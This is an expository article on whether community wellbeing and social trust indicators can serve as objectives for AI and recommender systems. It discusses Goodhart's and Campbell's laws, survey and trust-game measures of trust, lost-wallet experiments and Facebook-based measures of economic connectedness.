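# Community wellbeing and social trust indicators as objectives for AI systems

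## What the indicators are and what it means to make one an objective

Social trust and community wellbeing indicators are statistics about how people live together, such as the share who expect strangers to behave decently, the number who have someone to turn to, and how a town is faring as a whole. Social scientists and statistics offices built them, largely from survey answers, to describe and compare societies. Making one an objective means having a computer system, or the people who run it, push the number or a rough stand-in for it upward. Some technology companies and researchers have tried this since the mid-2010s. The idea appeals because software that decides what people read already pushes some number upward, often clicks or time spent, and trust or friendship sounds like a better thing to increase.

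### Trust, social capital, relational health, community wellbeing

Researchers call something like trust a construct because they can't observe it directly. They track it with an indicator, such as the share of survey respondents who say that most people can be trusted.

Social trust, also called generalized trust, is the expectation that most people, including strangers, will behave decently. A student who asks a stranger in a café to watch a laptop is acting on it. *Trust and social capital*, by the economist Yann Algan, uses a definition that covers institutions as well as people. Trust in courts, police or parliament is called institutional trust. Trustworthiness is whether the trusted person or institution actually behaves well, such as whether the stranger leaves the laptop alone. The difference matters when someone tries to raise trust, because people who become more trusting while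 strangers and courts behave no better than before may only have become easier to cheat.

Social capital is the broader term for the resources people draw from their relationships, shared norms and trust. A parent stuck at work who can text another parent to pick up both their children from school is using social capital. The two parents have a bonding tie if they belong to a close or similar group, such as a family, and a bridging tie if they come from different parts of town and would never have met without the school.

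Relational health is the quality of people's relationships, including support, belonging and the absence of loneliness. Someone who spends all day among colleagues but has nobody to call in an emergency has plenty of contact and poor relational health. *Social Connections and Loneliness in OECD Countries*, a report by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, looked at 23 European members in 2022. It found almost no correlation between seeing friends in person every day and feeling lonely most or all of the time (-0.02, where 0 means no relationship and -1 a perfect inverse one). Both are yes-or-no measures, which tends to keep correlations small, but the correlation between loneliness and dissatisfaction with one's relationships was still 0.24. A platform can easily count its users' contacts, but it would learn almost nothing from the count about who is lonely.

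Community wellbeing is how well a community is doing as a whole. May, Ibeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the American mindset on community well-being*, treat it as the mix of social, economic, environmental, cultural and political conditions that people themselves regard as essential to flourishing. A survey of how satisfied residents are with their own lives would give a good score to a town where most households are content at home, even if the bus had stopped running and nobody came to the meeting about flood defenses.

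### Objectives, proxies and reward models

An objective is the quantity that a system, or the team running it, works to increase. In software, it is a formula that assigns a single number to each possible output. For example, when someone opens a social media app, the program has perhaps a thousand posts it could show. It computes a score for each one, sorts them, and displays the top few. The score alone determines the ranking, so changing the formula changes what people see. Machine learning usually supplies some of the inputs to the formula, such as a prediction, learned from past behavior, of how likely the person is to comment.

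A proxy is a quantity used in place of the one that matters because it is easier to get. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) traces how YouTube went through several. Its recommendation team first used views. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive there, argued for watch time instead, saying that viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video. Google, YouTube's owner, later conceded that people may watch for longer without having a good time, and in 2015 YouTube began adding satisfaction measures from surveys that asked users about particular recommendations. Each proxy was arguably closer to what mattered than the one before, but survey answers are much harder to get than views.

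Chatbots are harder to score because nobody can write down a formula for good advice. Developers usually use a reward model instead. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and developers train the reward model to predict those judgments. In repeated rounds, the chatbot then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot's internal settings to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024), in *Positive AI*, count this method among the successes of technical work on aligning AI with human intentions. But the reward model predicts what a rater thinks of an answer while reading it, and the rater can't yet see whether the answer will leave people less lonely next month, which a developer might want to reward.

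### Four uses, from least pressure to most

People can use the same indicator in different ways, and for each use it helps to ask who or what is optimizing it.

1. Background monitoring. A statistics office publishes the number and people read it. More than 70% of OECD countries have some initiative for monitoring wellbeing across several dimensions, according to the OECD. Nobody optimizes the number directly, though a minister may hope that it rises.
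2. Evaluation before release. A developer tests a model, for instance on how it replies to a lonely user, and decides whether to ship it. The developer's staff do the optimizing, by choosing among versions and sending bad ones back for more work.
3. A target for a product team. Managers judge a team by the number, and its engineers look for anything that raises it. At YouTube, by Goodrow's account, engineers chased changes worth as little as 0.2% more watch time, and found around 150 of them in 2016.
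4. A reward inside training. The number, or a model's prediction of it, becomes the training signal. An algorithm does the optimizing, through a vast run of small adjustments that no person inspects one by one. A live ranking formula sits near this end of the scale too, since a program does the picking.

Pressure here means roughly how many alternatives are ranked by the indicator, and how rarely someone who understands its purpose checks the top-ranked one. The more alternatives a flawed indicator ranks, the more likely it is that the top one is there because of the flaw. A statistics office doesn't use the indicator to rank alternatives at all. A release test might choose among a handful of versions, a product team among hundreds of changes a year, and a training run among far more alternatives than anyone could read.

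The order is only approximate, and an indicator can gradually move from one use to another. A developer who runs the release test on every nightly build and keeps the builds that pass is close to training on the test. Some OECD governments that began by monitoring wellbeing now let it inform how they allocate money, which gives some people a stake in the measured result.

### Stray's proposal

Stray's 2020 paper argues for using community wellbeing metrics both as team targets and as terms in the software's formula, the two uses with the most optimization pressure. Stray treats a company's managers, engineers and algorithms as one optimizing system, so he sees both as places to put the same metric.

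Stray calls user control essential, but he doesn't think letting users decide what is good for them is sufficient. In practice, a person can handle only so many settings, and most people will leave most of them alone, so whoever picks the defaults makes the choice for them. The deeper problem is that a system can give all its users exactly what they ask for and still harm people who don't use it. One of his examples is a navigation system that sends cars down a formerly quiet street. Every driver gets a faster trip, but the residents have to live with the traffic and have no control over the settings on the drivers' phones.

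The same reasoning is an argument against adding up satisfaction scores. Stray criticizes both of his case studies, YouTube's satisfaction surveys and Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" goal, for aiming at individual outcomes. A sum of individual scores leaves out how people's choices affect one another, and it can rise while one city or one minority does worse. Atkinson, Bagnall and colleagues (2019), in *Being Well Together*, consider averaging appropriate for studying how local conditions affect each resident's own wellbeing, but not for studying how people are faring together. Americans seem to make the same distinction. In a survey of 5,620 Americans, May and colleagues found no significant association between people's own wellbeing and how they rated their community's, but trust among community members was associated with roughly double the odds of a higher community rating.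 These are perceptions from a single survey, so they can't show that trust produces better communities, but they suggest that a system tuned to personal satisfaction could miss what residents consider when they judge where they live.

Stray proposes a four-step procedure that starts with involving the community, which first requires deciding who the community is. It could be all the users in the world or the people on the formerly quiet street, and each choice is a decision about who counts. His template is WeBuildAI, a project in which the drivers, charities and others involved with a food-delivery non-profit built models of their own priorities, such as travel time and neighborhood poverty. The models then voted on where each donation should go. Stray leaves open how to do this with a billion users.

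The next step is to choose a metric, where possible from measures that experts have already vetted. The IEEE 7010 standard collects such measures for people who build AI. Homemade metrics can be badly misleading. Stray points out that a falling polarization score may only mean that minority voices have gone silent.

The company then uses the metric to evaluate the team's work, includes it in the algorithm's objective, or does both. Evaluating the team is useful because people with a wellbeing target can make changes that adjusting a ranking formula would not produce, such as dropping personalized ranking and showing posts chronologically.

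Finally, the company evaluates what happened to people and adapts, which may mean replacing the metric. Checking the system's output is not enough, because a news recommender could meet any target for diversity of viewpoints and still increase polarization, as exposure to opposing views can do. Stray also calls for transparency throughout, so that the community can take part and hold the company accountable.

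The two case studies support less than the proposal needs. They do show companies accepting a loss. When YouTube stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, watch time was down half a percent after three weeks, though it had more than recovered after three months. But neither company published any evidence that people's wellbeing had improved, or any record of consulting users about the metric, as Stray acknowledges. (He also discloses that his employer at the time, the non-profit Partnership on AI, took donations from Facebook and Google.) His argument against doing nothing is more persuasive, since a platform that doesn't choose a social metric still has some other metric. In a companion blog post, Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, he writes that large-scale optimization is already happening, and that there is little reason to expect ignorance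 and inaction to turn out better.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Stray does raise the standard objection, Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart came up with for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. Central banks had recently begun to control inflation through the money supply. Each had picked the measure of money with the steadiest past relationship to national income, and by 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property bust explained some of this, but Goodhart recalls in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), noticing that the breakdown looked worst in the measures the banks had chosen as targets. His law states that a regularity economists have found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". He meant it half as a joke and admits that he based it on limited observation.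 The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern supplied the popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Goodhart's usual explanation is that people change their behavior to meet the target. He adds that the authorities who set a target also want to report success, and may ignore manipulation when they notice it. An AI developer that picks its own metric and publishes its own score is in much the same position.

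Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programs, made a harsher version of this claim in the same decade. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the social process it is meant to monitor (quoted in ASCD's *Better Tests Don't Guarantee Better Instruction*). His clearest example came from Texarkana, where private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind. The contractors' pay depended on each pupil's gains on an achievement test, and an outside evaluator discovered that they were teaching the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors replied that the agreed goal was to improve scores on that test, and that they had done so. Campbell thought such tests could be a good guide to achievement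 so long as teachers aimed at general competence, but that making the score the goal made it a poor guide and also made the teaching worse.

The contractors' excuse is a fair description of a training algorithm, for which a higher score is all the goal there is.

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops predicting what it used to predict once it becomes a target. Campbell's law adds that targeting a measure can damage the thing being measured. For trust, this is the more worrying problem, because people who learn that a system has been encouraging them to trust strangers in order to raise a survey score have a new reason to be suspicious. Goodhart's law also bears on the case for increasing trust, which relies partly on correlations. Algan reports that differences in generalized trust are associated with about a fifth of the variation in income per head across 106 countries, and with 17%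 of the cross-country variation in life satisfaction. Those figures come from surveys taken to describe countries, and the correlations may not hold once an algorithm is trying to raise the scores.

Neither Goodhart's 1975 remark nor Campbell's law specifies how much pressure makes an indicator unreliable. Goodhart has since built a formal model of one case with Christopher Hennessy, in *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). In Campbell's wording, corruption increases with use, so a lightly used indicator could stay informative. We need evidence to show how heavily an indicator of trust or community wellbeing can be used before it stops being informative, whether in background monitoring, in evaluation before release, as a team's target, or as a reward in training.

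## How social trust is measured

Researchers mainly measure social trust by asking people about it in surveys, having people play a game with real money, or leaving wallets with strangers and counting how many are returned. Surveys are the cheapest method and go back the furthest. Anyone who wants to turn trust into an objective will probably start with survey answers, so it matters whether those answers match what people do.

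### The survey question

The standard question about social trust goes back to the American sociologist Morris Rosenberg in the 1950s. An interviewer asks people to choose between "most people can be trusted" and "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". A country's score is the share who choose the trusting statement. The General Social Survey in the United States and the World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries, both use this question.

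The two statements aren't really opposites. A shopkeeper can believe that nearly all customers are honest and still lock the till, so it isn't obvious which answer she should choose. Some pollsters avoid this problem by asking only whether most people can or can't be trusted. Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don't around the world* (2025) reports answers in that form for 25 countries, with 83% of Swedes, 55% of Americans and 14% of Turks saying that most people can be trusted. But UK Values' *UK public among most trusting in world*, which compares 24 countries, gives a Swedish figure of 63%. The two surveys come from different years, so wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, plotting the two figures on one chart would show a 20-point rise in Swedish trust, much of which might not be real.

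A yes-or-no answer also puts the mildly wary in the same group as people who trust nobody. In *Measuring Generalized Trust*, Lundmark, Gilljam and Dahlberg (2016) gave different versions of the question to different respondents, in one survey of 12,009 volunteers and another of a probability sample of 2,947 people. They concluded that the best version asks only whether it is possible to trust people, without mentioning care, and offers a scale of seven or eleven points. The European Social Survey already uses an eleven-point scale. According to *Social Trust Scale (ESS)*, from the German social science institute GESIS, the survey keeps the old wording at the two ends of the scale and adds two items, on whether people try to be fair and whether they try to be helpful. But a survey that changes its question can no longer compare new answers with old ones, and the old question is valuable largely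 because of its long record.

### Who "most people" are

A more serious difficulty is that respondents have to decide for themselves who "most people" are. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Assessing the validity of generalized trust questions*, asked people straight after the trust question who had come to mind. Many had thought of people they knew personally, and those respondents reported substantially higher trust. Researchers use the answers to measure trust in strangers, but these respondents were answering about their friends and colleagues.

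Landesvatter and Bauer (2024), in *How Valid Are Trust Survey Measures?*, ran a similar test on 1,500 Americans with three wordings of the trust question. Every respondent answered all three in random order and described who they had been thinking of. Coders labeled 1,000 of the descriptions by hand, and a language model trained on those labels classified the rest. When the question was about "most people", 31% of respondents had thought of someone they knew. The share was 30% when it was about people "you meet for the first time", perhaps because respondents had once met their friends for the first time too, and 13% when it was about "a total stranger".

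On the "most people" question, respondents who had thought of someone they knew scored about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale. If 31% of people score 6 points too high, the average is about 2 points too high. That error is tolerable in a single survey, but it becomes a problem when researchers compare groups that think of different people when they answer, because part of the difference in their scores will come from how they read the question.

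Landesvatter and Bauer also tried a more concrete question, asking whether a total stranger could be trusted to keep a damaging secret, repay a loan of $1,000, advise on money or look after a loved one. The share of respondents who thought of someone they knew was slightly higher than with the plain stranger question, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Researchers call differences in how widely people interpret "most people" across countries the radius problem. In *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?*, Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011) estimated this radius using newly added World Values Survey questions. These asked separately about trust in family, neighbors and people one knows personally, and about trust in people one meets for the first time, people of another religion and people of another nationality. If a country's answers about "most people" follow its answers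 about strangers and foreigners more closely than its answers about family and neighbors, respondents there are mostly picturing outsiders.

In 41 of the 51 countries, the trust question measures more or less what researchers want it to. But the circle of people respondents had in mind was substantially narrower in Confucian countries and wider in rich ones, and some countries moved a long way in the rankings once the researchers adjusted for this. Christian Welzel told The Local's *Survey* (2011) that South Koreans had the narrowest circle, followed by Thais and Chinese, who extended trust to familiar people "but not to strangers". The comparison from UK Values, in which China scores 64%, one point above Sweden, should therefore be treated with care, because Swedish and Chinese respondents who choose the trusting answer may be talking about quite different people.

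Kim and Kim, in *Defining and Measuring Generalized Trust*, found large discrepancies between answers to the "most people" and "stranger" questions in the Netherlands, France and Japan. They took this to mean that respondents differ in how wide a circle of people they think "most people" covers. The stranger wording looks like the better choice for a new survey, but it can't correct the decades of data already collected with the "most people" wording.

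### The trust game

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced the trust game in 1995 to see what people do when trusting someone might cost them money. In their version, two anonymous players each start with $10. The sender can pass any part of the $10 to the receiver, and the experimenter triples the amount passed. The receiver then decides how much to hand back, and the game ends.

The sender and receiver each start with $10, and any money the sender passes is tripled before it reaches the receiver, who can then return some of it. If the sender passes nothing, both finish with $10. If the sender passes everything, the receiver holds $40 and could return $20, which leaves each of them with twice what they started with. But the receiver could also keep all $40, with no rule or future round to discourage it. A sender who cares only about money should pass some on only if she expects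 the receiver, a stranger, to return more than a third of the tripled amount, because a third only repays what she passed. Researchers use the amount passed to measure trust and the amount returned to measure trustworthiness.

The game has two advantages over a survey. Players must risk money to look trusting, and they don't have to interpret a phrase like "most people". But some senders pass money because they are generous or enjoy a gamble, regardless of what they expect to get back. Experimenters can check for this with other tasks, such as a game in which one player decides how much to give away, or a choice between lotteries. The samples are also small. Noel Johnson and Alexandra Mislin gathered 151 repetitions of the game from 35 countries, which averaged 148 players each. Many of these players were university students, who may have more in common with students abroad than with the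 rest of their own country.

### Do the answers match the play?

*Measures of Interpersonal Trust* (Carlin, Love and Smith, 2017), a working paper for the OECD, makes the most thorough comparison. It covers 2,375 people in seven countries who answered the standard question and played the game as senders. People who gave the trusting answer did pass more money, but the correlation was only 0.11, which means the two measures have about 1% of their variation in common (0.11 squared). The correlation ranged from 0.05 in Spain and in one group of American students to 0.30 among students in Mexico.

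Part of the trouble is noise. If people answer partly at random, their answers can't correlate strongly with anything else. To estimate how noisy the question is, Carlin and colleagues compared the answers of people who had answered it twice, seven months apart. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.46 in Spain and 0.42 in Colombia. This correlation, called test-retest reliability, would be 1 if the answers contained no noise and nobody had changed their mind.

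The correction for noise works as follows. Suppose each answer is the person's real level of trust plus a random error. The reliability is then the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between people, here about 0.44, the average of the two countries. Random error makes the answers more spread out without bringing them any closer to the game results, and this shrinks the correlation by the square root of the reliability:

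observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Carlin and colleagues correct the correlation of 0.11 between the survey question and the game for noise in the question only. Dividing 0.11 by the square root of the question's reliability, 0.44, gives about 0.17. They say this nearly doubles the correlation, but the increase is about half, and the two measures still share only 3% of their variation. The game is about as noisy as the question, with a reliability between 0.41 and 0.48. Correcting for noise in both would raise the correlation to about 0.25, so noise explains some of the mismatch but not most of it.

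Uslaner would not call the question noisy. In *The Generalized Trust Questions in the 2006 ANES Pilot Study*, he considers generalized trust a stable value that parents pass on to children, and points out that at least three-quarters of Americans in several studies gave the same answer up to four years later. This is close to the seven-month result from Spain and Colombia. In a population split evenly between the two answers, random answers would match half the time, and a match rate of 75% works out to a correlation of 0.5. The disagreement is over why some people switched. Carlin and colleagues think that most of the switching is random, and they have a good argument. In an American study that put the question to the same people in 1972, 1974 and 1976, the correlation was 0.41, almost as high as after seven months in Spain and Colombia. If people had really been changing their minds, the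 longer gap should have lowered it a lot more.

Asking several questions reduces noise. A three-item trust scale documented by GESIS had a test-retest reliability of 0.78 in the UK and 0.79 in Germany. But a more reliable measure doesn't necessarily match behavior better. In Spain, the European Social Survey's three items matched play in the game no better than the older single question (0.06 against 0.07).

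Carlin and colleagues argue that 0.11 need not be disappointing, because the question is about whether a typical person in the respondent's society is trustworthy. They reason that everyone in one experiment faces the same pool of strangers, so the right answer is the same for all of them, and any differences in how much they send must come from their personalities. Trustworthiness should vary between societies, so they conclude that researchers should look for agreement by comparing countries.

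Agreement is somewhat better at the country level. When Carlin and colleagues matched the average amount sent in each of 167 game studies to the national survey score, the correlation was 0.22. But the studies come from only 36 countries, and many are from the United States, so they provide much less information than 167 independent studies would. With one average per country, the correlation was 0.29. If there were no relationship, a correlation that strong would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Most researchers wouldn't count that as statistically significant.

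The argument about society also doesn't fit well with another of their own results. In one round of the Spanish study, the researchers named a group, such as people from Madrid or supporters of a particular party, in both the question and the game. The correlation between individuals' answers and their play jumped from 0.05 to an average of 0.40. So people's answers can predict their behavior fairly well when the question and the game are about the same people, and much of the original mismatch probably comes from the vagueness of "most people". (Some of the 0.40 may reflect feelings about Madrid or a rival party, which is not generalized trust.)

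The paper also compared both measures with national income. Across all the studies, survey trust accounted for 18% of the differences in income per head and the game for 8%. Without the student samples, which left 40 studies, survey trust accounted for 20% and the game for 26%. In both cases, at most one measure remained significant when the researchers put them into the same calculation. This would be expected if the survey question and the game measured the same thing, but 40 studies are too few to confirm this.

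King's College London's *Measuring trust in social surveys* reports that in 2000 the economist Edward Glaeser and colleagues found that survey answers about trust were weak predictors of how trusting people were in experiments, but did correlate with how trustworthy they were. Perhaps people judge others partly by themselves. If so, a high national score may reflect how trustworthy people are more than how willing they are to trust others.

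### Lost wallets

Researchers can compare trust and trustworthiness directly with a wallet experiment. They can ask people how likely a stranger is to return a lost wallet, then drop some wallets on purpose and count how many are returned.

*Caring and sharing* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, combines data on whether people expect lost wallets to be returned with data on whether they are. A 2019 poll asked people around the world how likely they would be to get a lost wallet back if a neighbor, a stranger or a police officer found it. In an experiment published the same year, Alain Cohn and colleagues gave more than 17,000 wallets to employees of institutions such as hotels and banks in 40 countries and asked them to deal with the wallets. The employees contacted the owner in about 40% of cases when the wallet was empty and 51% when it contained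 money.

Countries where people expected more from strangers returned more wallets, with a correlation of 0.62. In two smaller experiments by the magazine *Reader's Digest*, the correlation was 0.71 in 1996 but 0.19 in 2018. The later experiment covered only one city in each of 16 countries, and a correlation based on so few places can vary widely by chance. Using the 1990s wallets, the economist Stephen Knack found that national return rates correlated at 0.65 with survey measures of social trust, a much stronger relationship than any found with the trust game. Together with Glaeser's result, this makes it more plausible that the standard survey question reflects how decently people behave, at least at the country level.

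People also underestimated how often strangers return lost wallets. The return rate for wallets with money was 1.83 times what respondents in the same countries expected from strangers. In Toronto, survey answers implied that 23% of wallets would come back, but over 80% did. In an experiment in 20 North American cities, finders returned two-thirds of 200 wallets, about double what Americans expected.

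The exact size of the gap is uncertain because nobody in the 2019 poll gave a percentage. Respondents chose between "not at all likely", "somewhat likely" and "very likely", and the researchers counted these as 0, 0.5 and 1. If "somewhat likely" meant 70% to the people who said it, they were less pessimistic than they appear. Counting it as 1 could at most double the expected rate, which would be enough to close a gap of 1.83. That is an unlikely reading of "somewhat", but the factor of almost two still depends partly on how the researchers coded the answers. The comparison also leaves out the empty wallets, and using only those would lower the ratio to roughly 1.4. The setting matters too, since a hotel clerk with a wallet on the desk in front of colleagues is in a different position from a stranger who finds one on an empty street.

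People who expect kindness from others tend to rate their lives more highly. Among 123,050 people, those who thought a lost wallet would very likely be returned rated their lives more than three-quarters of a point higher on a scale from 0 to 10. That is almost twice the difference associated with being unemployed, after allowing for country, age, health and other circumstances. Happy people may think better of strangers, so Helliwell and colleagues repeated the analysis with actual wallet return rates from the 40 countries, which don't depend on the respondents' mood. Those rates also predicted how people rated their lives. This is a useful check, though countries where strangers return wallets differ from other countries in many other ways.

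If people are too pessimistic, accurate information about how others behave could make them both more trusting and better informed. Survey scores would rise in that case, but they would also rise if something increased trust without increasing trustworthiness. Only a measure of behavior, such as the wallet count, can show whether the new level of trust is deserved.

### Large populations over years

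King's College London considers trust surveys a good source of estimates for whole populations, and useful for comparing countries and periods. The evidence mostly supports this. Random errors cancel out when enough people answer, so a question that is unreliable for each respondent can still give a steady national average. The radius problem doesn't cancel out, because if most people in a country picture their neighbors, a larger sample still measures trust in neighbors rather than in people generally. Comparing a country with its own past is therefore safer than comparing it with another country, provided the wording and interview method stay the same. For example, UK Values reports that the share of people in Britain who trust others rose from 29% in 1999 to 46% in 2022.

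Sudden jumps in measured trust deserve suspicion. Pew Research Center recorded a rise in Indonesia from 41% to 53% in a single year. A typical national poll of around 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a 12-point jump. But most researchers think trust changes slowly, so it would be wise to wait for another year or two of data before accepting that the rise is real. Small changes are hard to distinguish from sampling error. Detecting a one-point rise would take about 19,000 respondents in each of the two surveys.

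Much of the newest official work measures institutional trust, which is separate from social trust. OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that 40% of people in member countries have high or moderately high trust in their national government, while 43% have low or no trust in it, and that people trust the police and the courts considerably more. The OECD is also updating its 2017 guidelines on measuring trust, and the update focuses on public institutions. A developer looking for a current, well-documented "trust" indicator may well choose one of these, and would then be measuring what people think of their government.

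None of the three instruments can reliably score one person. With a reliability of 0.44 and an evenly split population, more than a quarter of people would give a different answer to the standard question seven months later, most of them probably for no particular reason. Their answers would also be poor predictors of whether they would trust a stranger with $10. The trust game is about as noisy and costs real money each time it is run.

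Measuring how a single conversation affects trust would be harder still. Suppose a chatbot company asked users the trust question before and after a chat. A user who had just talked about her sister would be more likely to have her sister in mind the second time, and Landesvatter and Bauer's results suggest that she would then give a more trusting answer. The company would record an improvement even though her opinion of strangers had not changed.

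## How social capital, relational health and community wellbeing are measured

Trust is an expectation, so researchers mostly measure it by asking people. In 2022, a team of economists that included staff of Meta, Facebook's owner, used records of social media friendships to map social capital across the United States. Such records are less useful for measuring loneliness, so researchers use questionnaires. To describe how a whole community is doing, statisticians combine many such measures into an index, and someone has to decide how much weight to give each one.

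### Economic connectedness

In *Social capital I*, Chetty, Jackson and colleagues (2022) measured how often people from different economic backgrounds are friends. They analyzed the friendships of 72.2 million American Facebook users aged 25 to 44, about 84% of the US population in that age range. Because they couldn't get incomes from Facebook, they trained a model to estimate each person's socioeconomic status from 22 variables, such as ZIP code, college and phone price. They then ranked each person against others of the same age and split the ranking at the median into a better-off half and a worse-off half.

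Economic connectedness compares the friends of worse-off people with the population as a whole:

economic connectedness = share of worse-off people's friends who are better off ÷ 50%

Nationally, 38.8% of worse-off people's friends are better off. Dividing that by 50%, better-off people's share of the population, gives a score of about 0.78, so they are 22% less common among worse-off people's friends than in the population. A score of 0 would mean that worse-off people have no better-off friends, and a score of 1 would mean that half of their friends are better off.

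A society where people chose friends without regard to class would score above 1, because better-off people have about 25% more friends than worse-off people. Chetty and colleagues calculate that better-off people would make up 55.6% of everyone's friends in such a society, which is a score of 1.11. The actual score is 30% below that benchmark.

Both people have to confirm a Facebook friendship, and most of these links are between people who have met. Still, the median user in the data had 382 friends, some of whom may not be friends in the usual sense. Counting only each person's ten closest friends, judged by public activity such as likes and tags, hardly changed the ranking of counties (a correlation of 0.99).

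Economic connectedness is a share, so it can rise without any new friendships, which matters especially to anyone who wants to use it as an objective. Someone with 100 friends, 39 of them better off, could reach a score of 1 by dropping 22 of the other 61.

### Cliques and volunteers

Chetty and colleagues also measured how tightly knit each place is. To calculate a person's clustering, they found the share of all possible pairs of that person's friends who were friends with each other. Someone with four friends has six pairs, and if three of them are friends, that person's clustering is 0.5. A community's score is the average over its residents. The theory is that friends who know one another can jointly put pressure on someone who behaves badly.

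The support ratio is the share of friendships within a community in which the two friends have at least one other friend in common. The reasoning is that a mutual friend is likely to hear if one friend lets the other down.

Civic engagement can be measured without friendship data. One measure, the volunteering rate, is the share of Facebook users who belong to at least one group whose title suggests volunteering or activism. Across states, this rate correlates at 0.58 with survey estimates of volunteering, even though joining a group takes only a click. Another measure counts the local civic organizations that have Facebook pages.

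All of these are respectable ways to measure social capital, and some of them barely move together. The correlations across counties are:

| | Economic connectedness | Clustering | Support ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 0.01 | | |
| Support ratio | -0.25 | 0.64 | |
| Volunteering rate | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

Knowing how clustered a county's friendships are tells you essentially nothing about whether they cross class lines.

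The measures also differ in how well they predict upward mobility, which Chetty and colleagues define as the average adult income rank of children whose parents were at the 25th percentile. They found a correlation of 0.65 between economic connectedness and upward mobility, and no strong relationship for any of the other measures. For a widely used Penn State index of civic participation, the correlation is 0.06. In Minneapolis, where economic connectedness is 0.98, children from low-income families reach the 43rd percentile of household income by age 35, or about $34,300. In Indianapolis, where economic connectedness is 0.65, they reach the 34th, or about $24,700.

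High mobility could instead be the cause of friendships between richer and poorer people, since people who grow up poor and do well may keep their old friends. But the correlation is still 0.44 when the researchers use friendships from high school and the status of the friends' parents, which the children's later earnings can't have affected. They also used earlier estimates, based on families that moved, of how much growing up in each county changes a child's adult income. Those effects were larger in more connected counties.

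The places do seem to help, but it is less certain that the friendships are the cause, because connected counties may have other advantages. Economic connectedness remained a strong predictor after the researchers allowed for local incomes, segregation and inequality, which makes other explanations less likely. However, the researchers did not deliberately raise connectedness to see what followed, and they list that as a question for future studies. A platform that made economic connectedness its objective would be testing that question.

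### Exposure and friending bias

A school can have few friendships across class lines because it has few better-off students, or because the students don't mix. Chetty, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *Social capital II*, separate the two. Exposure is the share of a group's members who are better off, divided by 50%. Friending bias is the extent to which worse-off members make fewer better-off friends than the group's makeup would predict:

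friending bias = 1 − (better-off share of friends ÷ better-off share of the group)

Suppose 40% of a school's students are better off, but only 30% of the friends that worse-off students make there are better off. Exposure is 40% ÷ 50% = 0.8, and friending bias is 1 − 30% ÷ 40% = 0.25. The school's economic connectedness is exposure multiplied by one minus the bias, or 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, which equals 30% ÷ 50%.

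"Bias" here is a statistical term and doesn't imply snobbery. A school that puts its better-off students in separate advanced classes will have high bias however friendly they are. Two large high schools in the Chicago area, Walter Payton and Evanston Township, have similar shares of students from better-off families, but friending bias is much higher at Evanston. The researchers suggest this is partly because Payton admits students by exam, so its students are more alike academically, while Evanston takes everyone in its area and its classes are more divided.

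Friending bias averages 0.17 in neighborhoods and -0.03 in religious groups, where worse-off people befriend better-off members slightly more often than those members' share of the group would predict. The setting itself seems to matter, not just churchgoers' openness to such friendships, because the same people show much more friending bias at work, at school and in their neighborhoods. Religious groups still add little to the national level of friendship between better-off and worse-off people, because the two tend to attend different ones.

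The relative importance of exposure and friending bias depends on the comparison. Better-off people have far more better-off friends than worse-off people do. Giving worse-off people the same mix of settings and the same exposure as better-off people would close 54% of that gap, and friending bias accounts for the other 46%. But when Chetty and colleagues compared the most and least connected fifths of ZIP codes, exposure explained 73% of the difference and friending bias only 16%.

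For a social network, friending bias is the more promising target, since software can influence who gets to know whom within a school but not who enrolls there. Unfortunately it is also harder to measure. Using parents' status, the reliability of the estimates for individual high schools is 0.99 for exposure and 0.58 for friending bias, so a school's apparent improvement could easily be noise. (A friend recommender could also inflate connectedness with links that nobody uses.)

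Most countries have no equivalent data. According to the OECD, Statistics Netherlands uses tax, school and address records to list each resident's potential neighbors, colleagues and classmates. These lists are a good measure of exposure across a whole country, but they don't show who became friends.

### Is social capital one thing?

People often describe a community's social capital as a single quantity, and the American data give this some support. Counties with more volunteering tend to score slightly higher on economic connectedness, clustering and support, so volunteering is a passable choice for a single rough measure of civic life.

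Chetty and colleagues treat economic connectedness as a form of bridging social capital and clustering as closer to bonding, and a community can have plenty of one without the other. They quote the sociologist Alejandro Portes, who wrote in 1998 that people in poor urban neighborhoods often get by through close ties with relatives and friends in the same position, but that those ties rarely lead to anyone who knows about jobs elsewhere.

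Clustering and the support ratio can conflict with economic connectedness. Imagine a town of twenty people in two groups of ten, one better off and one worse off, where everyone is friends with everyone in their own group and nobody in the other. Clustering and the support ratio are both 1, the highest possible score, while economic connectedness is 0. Suppose one worse-off resident then makes a friend in the other group. The resident's nine existing friends form 36 pairs, all of whom know each other. The tenth friend adds nine pairs who don't, so the resident's clustering drops from 1 to 36/45, or 0.8. The town's support ratio also falls, because the two new friends have no friend in common. A system set to increase clustering would therefore count the town's first friendship across class lines as a loss.

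High clustering does not show whether outsiders are merely absent or unwelcome. The main reason for valuing clustering is that friends can pressure one another to behave well, but a close group can use the same pressure to stop its members from mixing with people the group disapproves of.

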